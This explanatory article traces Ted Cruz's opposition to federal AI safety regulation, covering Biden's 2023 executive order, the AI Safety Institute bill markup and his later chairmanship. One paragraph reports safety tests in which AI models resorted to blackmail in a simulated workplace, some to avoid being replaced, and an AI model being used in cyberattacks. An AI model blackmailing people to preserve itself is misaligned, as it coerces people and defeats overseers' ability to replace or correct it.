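# Ted Cruz's opposition to AI safety regulation as Senate Commerce ranking member, 2023–2024

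## The committee, the 2023 executive order and the AI Safety Institute

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, was the senior Republican on the US Senate Commerce Committee in 2023 and 2024, when Congress first considered broad legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). He opposed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, European-style regulation, and a bill that would have established the government's new AI Safety Institute in law. In November 2024 he asked the Justice Department to investigate a British research institute that works on AI policy.

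### The committee and its ranking member

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation is responsible for nineteen subjects, from the Coast Guard to sports, according to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Authority and Rules of Senate Committees, 2023–2024* (2023). AI is not listed, but several of the subjects cover it in practice: interstate commerce, consumer products and services, science and technology policy, and "standards and measurement". The *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the agencies the committee oversees. They include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. The most relevant agency here is the National Institute of Standards and Technology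 (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards.

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cruz was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee's *Legislative Activities Report* (2025) lists fourteen majority and thirteen minority members, so one defection could decide an otherwise party-line vote.

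The chair sets the committee's agenda, and time was scarce. Over the two years the committee received 501 bills and held eleven executive sessions, the meetings at which it votes on bills and nominations. A session in which members amend bills and vote on sending them to the full Senate is called a markup. A ranking member cannot add a bill to the agenda or remove one. Like any other member, he can file amendments and ask for roll-call votes, which record each senator's position and use up meeting time. Both rest on general Senate practice, since the committee's own rules do not mention a right to either.

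Those rules do give the minority some ways to delay bills. The committee can report a bill only if a majority of members is present, including at least one from the minority, so a united minority could in principle stop a vote by staying away. Members must also file a bill at least 48 hours before the meeting unless the chair and the ranking member both agree to waive the deadline.

Outside the committee room, a ranking member can write letters, which may attract publicity but can't compel an answer. Only the chair can issue subpoenas, and the ranking member must approve them or let 72 hours pass without objecting. If he objects, the full committee can still vote to authorize the subpoena. Cruz could therefore obstruct a subpoena from Cantwell but could not issue one himself. After he became chair in 2025, he tried to gain the power to issue subpoenas alone, according to the Future of Life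 Institute.

### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023), and most of it requires federal departments to write guidance, reports or plans by a deadline. Only a few provisions applied directly to private companies.

The main provision, Section 4.2, told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies that were building, or intended to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company had to report its training plans and how it protected them, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), and the results of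 red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their clusters' locations and computing power.

The order set a temporary threshold until the Commerce Department wrote its own. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, that most models then on the market had used up to about 10²⁵ operations. That was a tenth of the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

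The order relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense. A second set of duties relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Neither set of duties took full effect immediately. At the end of July 2024, nine months after the signing, Kelly said the department had not yet finalized its rules for developers' reports.

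Biden's description of section 4.2 went further than its text. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said the order would make companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", which suggested a licensing system. Section 4.2 requires companies to report information, but it sets no standard that a model must pass and gives no official the power to hold up a release. The Department of Commerce described its share of the work more accurately, as "reporting requirements and voluntary measures".

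NIST was responsible for most of the voluntary part. Section 4.1 gave the agency 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing, to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and to help make test environments available. No company had to follow the guidelines, but once NIST had published its red-team guidance, developers above the threshold had to report how their models performed in tests based on it.

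Section 4.3 directed the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's existing risk framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Agencies were then to take steps "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". This was the order's clearest step toward making a voluntary standard mandatory, and calling the NIST work purely voluntary overlooks it.

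The order used softer language where the president had less authority. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, so it only "encouraged" the FTC to consider using its existing powers, including rulemaking, to protect competition, consumers and workers.

Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that AI has generated or heavily altered. The Commerce Department was to survey methods for labelling and detecting such material, including watermarks (hidden marks that are hard to remove), and then issue guidance on them. The White House budget office would then tell agencies how to label and authenticate what the government published, but the section did not require private companies to label anything.

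The order's provisions on discrimination were spread across several sections, and almost all were addressed to officials. Section 7 directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights law where AI was involved. It directed the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring with AI, and the housing department to publish guidance on tenant screening. It encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they supervise to check their lending models for bias or disparities affecting protected groups.

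Section 10.1 covered the government's own use of AI. It called for minimum safeguards, such as "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts", wherever a federal system affects people's rights or safety. Disparate impact is a rule or system's unequal effect on a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The section also called for recommendations on testing generative AI for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs", and on applying the minimum safeguards to systems that agencies buy. Companies that wanted to sell to the government probably could not ignore these provisions, though companies with no federal customers could.

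### The European contrast

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that sorts AI systems by risk. It took effect in August 2024, and its duties phase in over several years. It bans a few uses, including some forms of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight before they go on the market. Chatbots and similar systems have a lighter requirement to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and most other software faces no new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. Companies that break the rules face fines, with a maximum of 7 percent of worldwide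 turnover for banned uses. Biden's order had no equivalent of the bans or the pre-sale requirements.

### Cantwell's welcome

Cruz objected to the order as a whole, while Cantwell, the committee's chair, praised it on the day Biden signed it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's statement *Cantwell Applauds President Biden’s Executive Order on AI*, she applauded a "swift response" to rapid advances in the technology. She also praised the order's support for workers, its measures against deepfakes, and its training and technical assistance "to fight algorithmic discrimination". But she thought Congress also had to pass a permanent framework, and the first item on her list was a new safety institute at the Commerce Department that would set standards for third-party testing. Biden also asked for legislation when he signed the order.

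### An institute without a statute

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute later that week, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. According to its release, which cites no act of Congress, the department would establish the institute through NIST to support the work the order had assigned to the department. Congress had not created the institute or defined its duties, but it had given NIST a general legal mandate on AI. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* cites the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which directs the agency to support AI development and carry out a 2020 AI law.

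How much that matters is disputed. National Review's opinion article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) argues that the institute had no authorization "to receive funding or even exist". That seems too strong, because departments often set up offices under general powers they already hold, and NIST already had a mandate to work on AI. The article also says that Congress had never appropriated money for the institute, but the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted a larger budget for it, puts its funding for fiscal year 2024 at $10 million in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Even $10 million was small compared with the budget of the UK AI Safety Institute, which Kelly's interviewer at CSIS put at about $65 million a year.

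The word "regulatory" in the article's title is harder to defend, at least for the institute as it stood in mid-2024. Kelly described its work as testing advanced models, writing guidance and doing research, and told CSIS, "We're not a regulatory organization." A different part of the Commerce Department was responsible for the reporting rules under the Defense Production Act. She spoke to CSIS on July 31, 2024, the day the Senate committee voted on the institute's future, so the interview is a good guide to what the senators were voting on.

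By then the institute had published a strategy and gathered a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other groups to advise it. It had hired Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on training AI systems with human feedback, as head of safety. Five days before the vote it had released its first draft guidance, on how developers can keep people from deliberately misusing powerful models, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. The draft sets out seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. The institute had not yet tested any model before its release. Kelly expected such testing to begin within months, based on voluntary promises from the leading developers.

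Supporters of a statute worried first that the institute might not survive without one. The Center for AI Policy pointed out that the department that had set up the institute could shrink or abolish it without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on returning to office in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself end the institute, but a month later Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for anyway".

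Supporters of the institute also wanted the United States to lead in AI standards. Two days before the committee vote, more than 45 organizations wrote to Cantwell, Cruz and their House counterparts, asking them to authorize the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes their warning that without such a body the United States "risks ceding leadership to other countries" that were already developing their own AI metrics and tests. The organizations also argued that voluntary standards would make it less risky for businesses to adopt AI.

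*Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories like these invite a charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. National Review made that charge in October, after a later letter from the industry. The July list supports it only weakly, because it also includes universities, consumer advocates, small start-ups and EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, and because the letter asked for voluntary standards, which are a poor way to shut out competitors. Still, large companies usually have more influence than small ones over such standards, and a voluntary standard can later become mandatory, as section 4.3 of the order shows.

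Some Republicans supported NIST and its new institute. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, liked NIST because it served every part of government. He told Bloomberg Government, in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, that the agency might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical help. Todd Young of Indiana was the lead Republican sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act, the bill to authorize the institute, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Roger Wicker of Mississippi cosponsored it. All three served with Cruz on the Commerce Committee.

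## Cruz's case against the executive order and European-style regulation

Cruz took his position on AI law before either the executive order or the AI Safety Institute existed. Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area", he told a Politico event on June 15, 2023, according to Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing‘ in AI regulation*. He joked that the Senate's median age was "about 142" (it was just over 65). Congress's lack of knowledge is a reason to wait until it knows more, but a poor reason to do without expertise. One purpose of the institute, which Cruz later opposed, was to give the government that expertise.

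### The 2023 hearing statement and the FTC letter

Three months later, Cruz turned the remark into a policy. The statement he submitted to a subcommittee hearing on September 12, 2023, appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. He answered calls for a pause in AI development with "let's pause before we regulate." He objected to proposals for licensing, a new agency to police computer code, and compulsory impact assessments like those in American environmental law. Cruz argued that Congress should first work out what existing laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already covered. He accepted that AI carried some risks but doubted that misinformation, discrimination or security problems were "even worthy of new regulation."

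The same day, Cruz released a letter to FTC chair Lina Khan, dated September 11. It was drafted with help from ChatGPT, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC’s Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*. The FTC had sent OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, a civil investigative demand (a compulsory request for documents and answers), which had leaked in July. Cruz argued that the agency could punish unfair or deceptive acts but could not search training data for bias or misinformation, because Congress had never authorized it and much of the data was constitutionally protected speech. He wrote that computer code had "no inherent ability" to violate civil rights law apart from its use by a consumer. He compared the FTC's approach to regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry.

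This distinction between use and design explains how Cruz could call the Civil Rights Act sufficient and still object when a regulator looked for discriminatory data. One practical weakness is that an employer who buys a screening tool may be liable for its discrimination but usually can't inspect the data behind it. The FTC had also taken some interest in models before, when in 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. That case was about deceiving customers, though, so Cruz had a stronger argument about bias.

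The letter is inconsistent on the law. Cruz first says that the FTC needs "reason to believe" that a company holds evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). One of his eight questions then asks whether the FTC had reason to believe that OpenAI had itself broken the law. That is a much higher standard, and an agency would normally investigate to find out whether it can meet it.

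### His answer to the executive order

The order Biden signed seven weeks later created neither a licensing system nor an agency to police code, but Cruz opposed it. In 2024 he and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, published a Wall Street Journal article titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". It opens by praising President Clinton's "hands-off approach" to the early internet, which Cruz and Gramm credited with extraordinary growth (Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*).

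Cruz developed the comparison at a hearing on July 11, 2024. In his statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*, he accused the Biden administration and many senators of "suggesting the EU model for AI". This is a mostly inaccurate description of the order, which relied mainly on reporting. He was fairer in calling the government's guidance "supposedly-optional", because the order did plan to make some of it mandatory for critical infrastructure. He also dismissed official concern about bias as code for "speech police", a charge he pressed further that November.

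In September 2023, Cruz attached to his own statement one from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that contained some of the best evidence against the European model. The foundation complained that the EU's original proposal called for "error-free" data sets, which no developer could supply. The objection was sound, and European legislators softened the text. The final Act requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

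Cruz made his case most fully on July 31, 2024, at the start of the meeting where the committee voted on the AI Safety Institute. The speech, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, makes four arguments, about the internet, theoretical dangers, regulatory capture and China.

### The internet and the gap with Europe

In his historical argument, Cruz says that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993, that the United States then regulated the internet lightly while Europe regulated it heavily, and that the American economy is now "nearly 50 percent larger". He concludes that light regulation produced the lead and that AI should be regulated lightly too.

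His figure is right at market exchange rates. According to World Bank data, American output in 2023 was roughly $27.7 trillion and the EU's was roughly $18.6 trillion, a gap of 49 percent. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences, the gap falls to well under 10 percent. Purchasing-power parity is the better measure of how much each economy produces, though exchange rates better reflect financial weight in the world.

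Even the larger gap has causes unrelated to the internet. Between 1993 and 2023, the American population grew by about 29 percent and the EU's by about 6 percent, which accounts for roughly half of the lead at market rates. The timing also fits Cruz's argument poorly, because in 2008, fifteen years after his starting point, the euro was strong and the EU's economy was the larger of the two at market rates.

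The digital sector is also too small to explain the roughly $9 trillion difference. Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, told a House committee that the American digital economy had a gross output of over $4 trillion in 2022. That figure counts some inputs more than once, and Europe's own digital output would have to be subtracted from it. Cruz could point out that the internet also made shops, banks and factories more productive, but European firms had the internet too.

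Kraus questions the history. Clinton signed laws that shielded online platforms from liability and temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access, but his administration also brought an antitrust case against Microsoft, and Congress passed a children's online privacy law. Most of the EU's major technology rules came long after American companies were dominant, so they cannot have caused that dominance. The 2002 ePrivacy Directive is an exception, and it may have reduced venture capital investment in online advertising. Kraus thinks the lack of common EU rules was often the bigger obstacle, because a growing company faced a different regulatory system in each member state.

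A narrower version of Cruz's argument is more convincing. The free-market R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, and light regulation probably helped some of them grow. On AI itself, Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent in the United States. The American figure is high for a country with no general AI law.

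### "Theoretical" dangers

Cruz told the committee that AI's existential dangers "are all theoretical; we've never actually seen such damage". He argued that because advocates of broad regulation relied on those dangers, Congress should legislate only against harms it could already identify. In 2023 he had supported this point by citing past panics over automobiles, typewriters and weaving machines.

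The factual claim was true in July 2024 and remains true. But the absence of an existential disaster so far is weak evidence about the risk, because nobody could legislate after one. Congress required licenses for civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, before any had suffered a serious accident. A legislature could also make the opposite mistake, since it would never stop legislating if it acted on every imaginable catastrophe. The automobile is an odd example, because cars did turn out to be dangerous and Congress introduced federal safety standards for them in 1966.

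Some lesser dangers have since become real. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases. The model did most of the technical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Earlier that year Anthropic had published tests in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail in a simulated workplace, some of them to avoid being replaced. Neither case was existential, since the attacks were ordinary espionage carried out faster and the blackmail was simulated. But they show that Cruz's division between theoretical and real dangers leaves out many that fall between the two. The order's reporting rule covered models that could help with cyberattacks, and Cruz himself listed "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" among the risks worth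 guarding against now.

Politicians still disagreed about AI risk in September 2026, after new warnings from the industry about national security. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called fears of human extinction overstated and President Trump called the issue a "hoax", while members of both parties proposed safety bills. Cruz's record is mixed. The Texas Tribune reported that in 2025 an advocacy group planned advertisements about past warnings by Cruz and other conservatives that AI might surpass humans and "go rogue".

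### Regulatory capture

Cruz describes a process of regulatory capture in which leading AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He argues that the rules then protect those companies from smaller competitors. If he is right, a company's support for regulation is a reason for suspicion.

He had evidence for the early steps. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate panel for an agency to license the most powerful models, which was close to what Cruz feared. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. Paul Christiano, the AI Safety Institute's head of safety, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Politico also reported that the RAND Corporation,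 a research organization, had helped to draft the executive order. Cruz then wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in September 2024. He asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to identify staff who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024).

RAND does not sell AI, however, and much of the industry did not welcome the order. The Washington Times (2023) reported on the day of the signing that it was "under fire from Big Tech". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, published *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, in which its vice president called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme".

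The last step of the sequence, regulatory capture, fits the order worst. The order's main duty had a high computing threshold, so it would have fallen on the richest developers and spared start-ups. Capture is a more serious objection to licensing, or to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, where a small company may need the same paperwork as a large one. The evidence shows that AI companies and their allies had good access to the people writing policy, but not that they obtained an order that protected them.

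### The race with China

Cruz argues that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI by any means, and that regulation would let China take the lead by slowing American developers. Later, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he warns that losing the race would be "devastating for global values".

Cruz's evidence in July 2024 was a New York Times report, published that week, on how China was using open-source AI to catch up. The report does little to support his conclusion, because China was catching up while the United States had no general AI statute, so American regulation can't have been the cause. China also regulates AI, and since August 2023 it has required security assessments for many public chatbots. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion article on the New York State Senate's website, argues that China has far more national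 AI regulation than the United States and that this has not stopped it from catching up.

Kraus accepts that deregulation can sometimes help American developers but points out that some rules help too. One example is a bill to require location tracking in advanced chips, which would make export controls easier to enforce. The strength of the argument depends on how much delay a particular rule causes. A license that held up each new model for months could matter in a close race, while a report on tests a company has already run would cause little delay. Cruz did not estimate how much delay the order would cause in either of his July speeches.

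### "Incremental and targeted": the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cruz supported some AI legislation but wanted it to be "incremental and targeted". His example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he introduced in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

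The Act also requires sites that host users' content to remove the image within 48 hours of a victim's valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this requirement, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

The Senate passed the bill without objection in December 2024, but the House did not act before the session ended. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May. In January 2026, Kraus called it the only major AI bill that Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

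Free-speech groups supported the aim of the TAKE IT DOWN Act but not its removal system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the removal duty covers more material than the criminal provision does, and that a 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to delete material before checking it. American copyright law has a similar system, but it lets users contest a removal and penalizes knowingly false requests, while the act does neither. Trump added to the worry in March 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the law himself. The objection is awkward for Cruz because he had accused the FTC of policing speech and then gave it a law to enforce that requires platforms to remove some speech.

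The Act follows his distinction between use and design, because it punishes the person who publishes an image and places no requirements on the developer of the AI model. This approach works when a victim can report the harm and a remedy still helps afterwards. It offers no model for the executive order's central concern, that an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, because a removal request would come too late.

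### Cruz as committee chair

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Cruz became chair of the committee in January 2025. Trump revoked the executive order that month and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Within a month, Kraus writes, the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had removed AI guidance from their websites. Cruz later said the order "would have crippled AI in America", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The order had been in force for less than fifteen months, which was too short to test that prediction.

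Once the federal order was gone, Cruz turned to state regulation. The House had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. To satisfy Senate budget rules, Cruz rewrote the ban so that states would have to give up regulating AI for ten years to get money from a $500 million AI fund. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas's new AI law would probably have put the state's share at risk. A year earlier, Cruz had recommended state privacy laws, including Texas's, as a starting point for Congress.

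More than 260 state legislators and 40 state attorneys general objected to the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, so Cruz voted against his own proposal.

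In September 2025, Cruz published a five-part plan for AI policy and a first bill, the SANDBOX Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes this as a "light-touch" approach. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules. Under Cruz's bill, a company could ask an agency to waive a regulation for up to two years, and renewals could extend the waiver to ten years in total. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House science office, which would make the final decision. Kraus notes that the program could not waive acts of Congress or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that Democrats questioned the administration's wider AI plans at a hearing the same day.

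By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating what the press described as an AI safety bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If that was the bill Cruz was working on, its power to block models went further than anything in Biden's order. The talks then stalled. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

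That same day Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his AI Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The next day Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn's bill was about as targeted as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it relied on private lawsuits, which Cruz had criticized as a gift to trial lawyers when a 2024 privacy bill included them.

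## The July 2024 committee vote on the AI Safety Institute bill

On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Cruz offered a series of amendments to defeat or rewrite the bill. The best-documented amendment failed, but the committee accepted another that would have stopped federal agencies from encouraging AI developers to prevent disparate impacts.

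### What the bill would have done

The version of the bill that the committee sent to the full Senate gave NIST 90 days to establish the institute (GovInfo, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). The institute's mission was to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems.

The institute would have assessed systems using information that was public or that companies volunteered. It would have supported red-team tests, catalogued existing tests and checked how well they worked, and published advice on protecting the computers used to train models. It would also have written voluntary guidelines on detecting and labelling synthetic content. NIST would have consulted a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups at least quarterly.

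Several clauses limited the institute's reach. The bill gave NIST's director no new enforcement authority. Companies could mark what they shared as confidential, which exempted it from public records requests and kept it from other agencies. A separate program, run with the Energy Department, would have let developers volunteer their models for testing, giving priority to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. The program could not force anyone to disclose information, and it would have expired after seven years.

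The reported bill was also narrower than the original. Cantwell's April 2024 version listed twenty functions for the institute, including voluntary guidelines for keeping AI systems from violating privacy "or other rights". The reported version listed seven, though the list was not exhaustive, and omitted the guidelines on rights. It changed "safe" development of AI to "reliable and secure" development.

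### Cruz's objections and the bill's supporters

Cruz told the committee that the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from large technology companies, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. "Radical" does not fit an advisory body with no new enforcement power. The rest of the charge had some basis, since Kelly had worked on economic policy at the White House before becoming the institute's director, and its head of safety had once worked at OpenAI. But the bill kept the institute inside NIST and gave companies a place in the consortium, which could only advise.

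His complaint about NIST itself was stronger. He objected that Biden's order had given the agency the job of "guiding all other Federal agencies and private industry" on standards for regulating AI. He also criticized NIST's new guidance on generative AI for listing misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among its risks. That guidance was voluntary, but agencies could make it mandatory, as the order planned to do with some NIST guidance for critical infrastructure. The bill neither required nor prevented this. An amendment barring agencies from making the institute's guidance mandatory without a new law would have dealt with the problem and left the institute in place.

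The bill's Republican cosponsors were Young, Blackburn, Wicker and Rounds. Blackburn's reasons for supporting it had little to do with catastrophic risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, she praised the bill for using national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, in her home state of Tennessee, and for requiring a search for regulations that hold AI back. She also thought it would help detect fentanyl and improve border security.

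FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* reported that OpenAI, which had endorsed the bill two days earlier, also supported two other AI bills considered that day, and that Google supported a different pair. Cruz saw this kind of support as evidence of regulatory capture.

### The amendments that failed

Axios reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments before the meeting. An industry source told Axios that the amendments could take up hours other senators did not want to waste.

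The most ambitious amendment would have replaced the whole bill with one that imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations found in Biden's order or in the AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House statement of principles from 2022. It would also have required Congress to approve all major AI rules from the Commerce Department and prohibited agencies from dealing with the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". The amendment had no cosponsors. FedScoop and MeriTalk mention no vote on it in their accounts of the meeting, and the committee approved Cantwell and Young's version instead. Cruz supported another ten-year moratorium in 2025, this time on state AI laws.

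A simpler amendment would have removed the institute and left the rest of the bill, including the testing programs and prize competitions. The law firm DLA Piper reported in *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) that this amendment also failed, but did not give a vote count.

Cruz also proposed an amendment to repeal Biden's order, noting that the Republican platform adopted earlier that month promised to do so. The committee rejected it 14–12, according to Citizen Portal's *Congress debates critical AI regulations amid rising tensions* (2024), an AI-written summary of the meeting. FedScoop confirms the defeat but not the count. The count is plausible because the majority had fourteen seats and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records another 14–12 vote that day, on a broadband bill.

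If senators voted along party lines, twelve of the thirteen Republicans supported repeal, including at least two of the three who had sponsored the institute bill. Those sponsors would have been willing to keep the institute but lose the order that had given it most of its work. Cruz told the committee he expected Trump to rescind the order if he won the election, and Trump did so less than six months later.

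Another failed amendment, quoted by DLA Piper, would have barred the president from regulating or overseeing the AI industry "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress". It would have changed little if a general law such as the Civil Rights Act counted as explicit authorization. But if the law had to mention AI, agencies might have been unable to apply older laws to AI. That would have undercut Cruz's 2023 argument that Congress should see what existing laws covered before writing new ones.

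The committee also voted 14–12 against an amendment that would have banned applying environmental impact assessments to AI development and decision-making, according to Citizen Portal's *Senator Cruz battles Biden's AI regulation agenda* (2024), another AI-written summary. The amendment seems to have targeted proposals for compulsory AI impact assessments modelled on environmental law, which Cruz had attacked in September 2023. He was probably not thinking of data centers' use of power and water.

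Cruz's proposal on international agreements would have required federal agencies to notify Congress and get its approval before making even non-binding AI agreements with foreign governments. Citizen Portal describes the proposal but not what happened to it. The requirement would have affected the institute directly, because in April 2024 the United States and Britain had signed a non-binding agreement for their safety institutes to develop tests together. Presidents of both parties make many such agreements without a vote in Congress, so requiring approval for each AI agreement would have been a large change in a field with little binding law.

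### Section 304

The successful amendment became section 304 of the bill. It gave the president seven days to issue a directive, through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on AI and other automated systems. The directive would have prohibited any federal agency rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen listed concepts.

Nine of the thirteen come almost word for word, and in the same order, from Executive Order 13950, which Trump signed in September 2020. The order called them "divisive concepts" and restricted their use in training for federal employees, the military and government contractors. They include the claims that one race or sex is inherently superior to another, that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past, and that a hard work ethic is racist. A federal judge blocked the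 parts of the order that covered contractors and grants, and Biden revoked it on his first day in office.

These nine items would probably have changed little, because federal guidance on AI did not usually make such claims. The other four were written for AI and would have changed a good deal. Agencies could no longer have encouraged:

- designing AI systems "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts";
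- modifying the data that goes into a system to prevent disparate impacts;
- assessing a system for disparate impact or equity before using it;
- having federal agencies review input data to ensure that a system met their view of bias or misinformation and contained nothing contrary to the government's position.

The restriction on data could have affected NIST's guidance on face recognition, for example. In 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. One remedy is to train the system on a wider range of faces. Section 304 would have barred NIST from recommending this to prevent disparate impact, though NIST might still have recommended it to improve accuracy.

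American law can hold an employer liable for a hiring test that screens out one racial group at a higher rate, if the employer cannot justify the test as a business necessity. A directive cannot repeal that law, so employers who bought AI screening tools would still have faced lawsuits over unequal results. But the ban on encouraging assessments would have stopped the agency that enforces the law from advising them to check for such results first.

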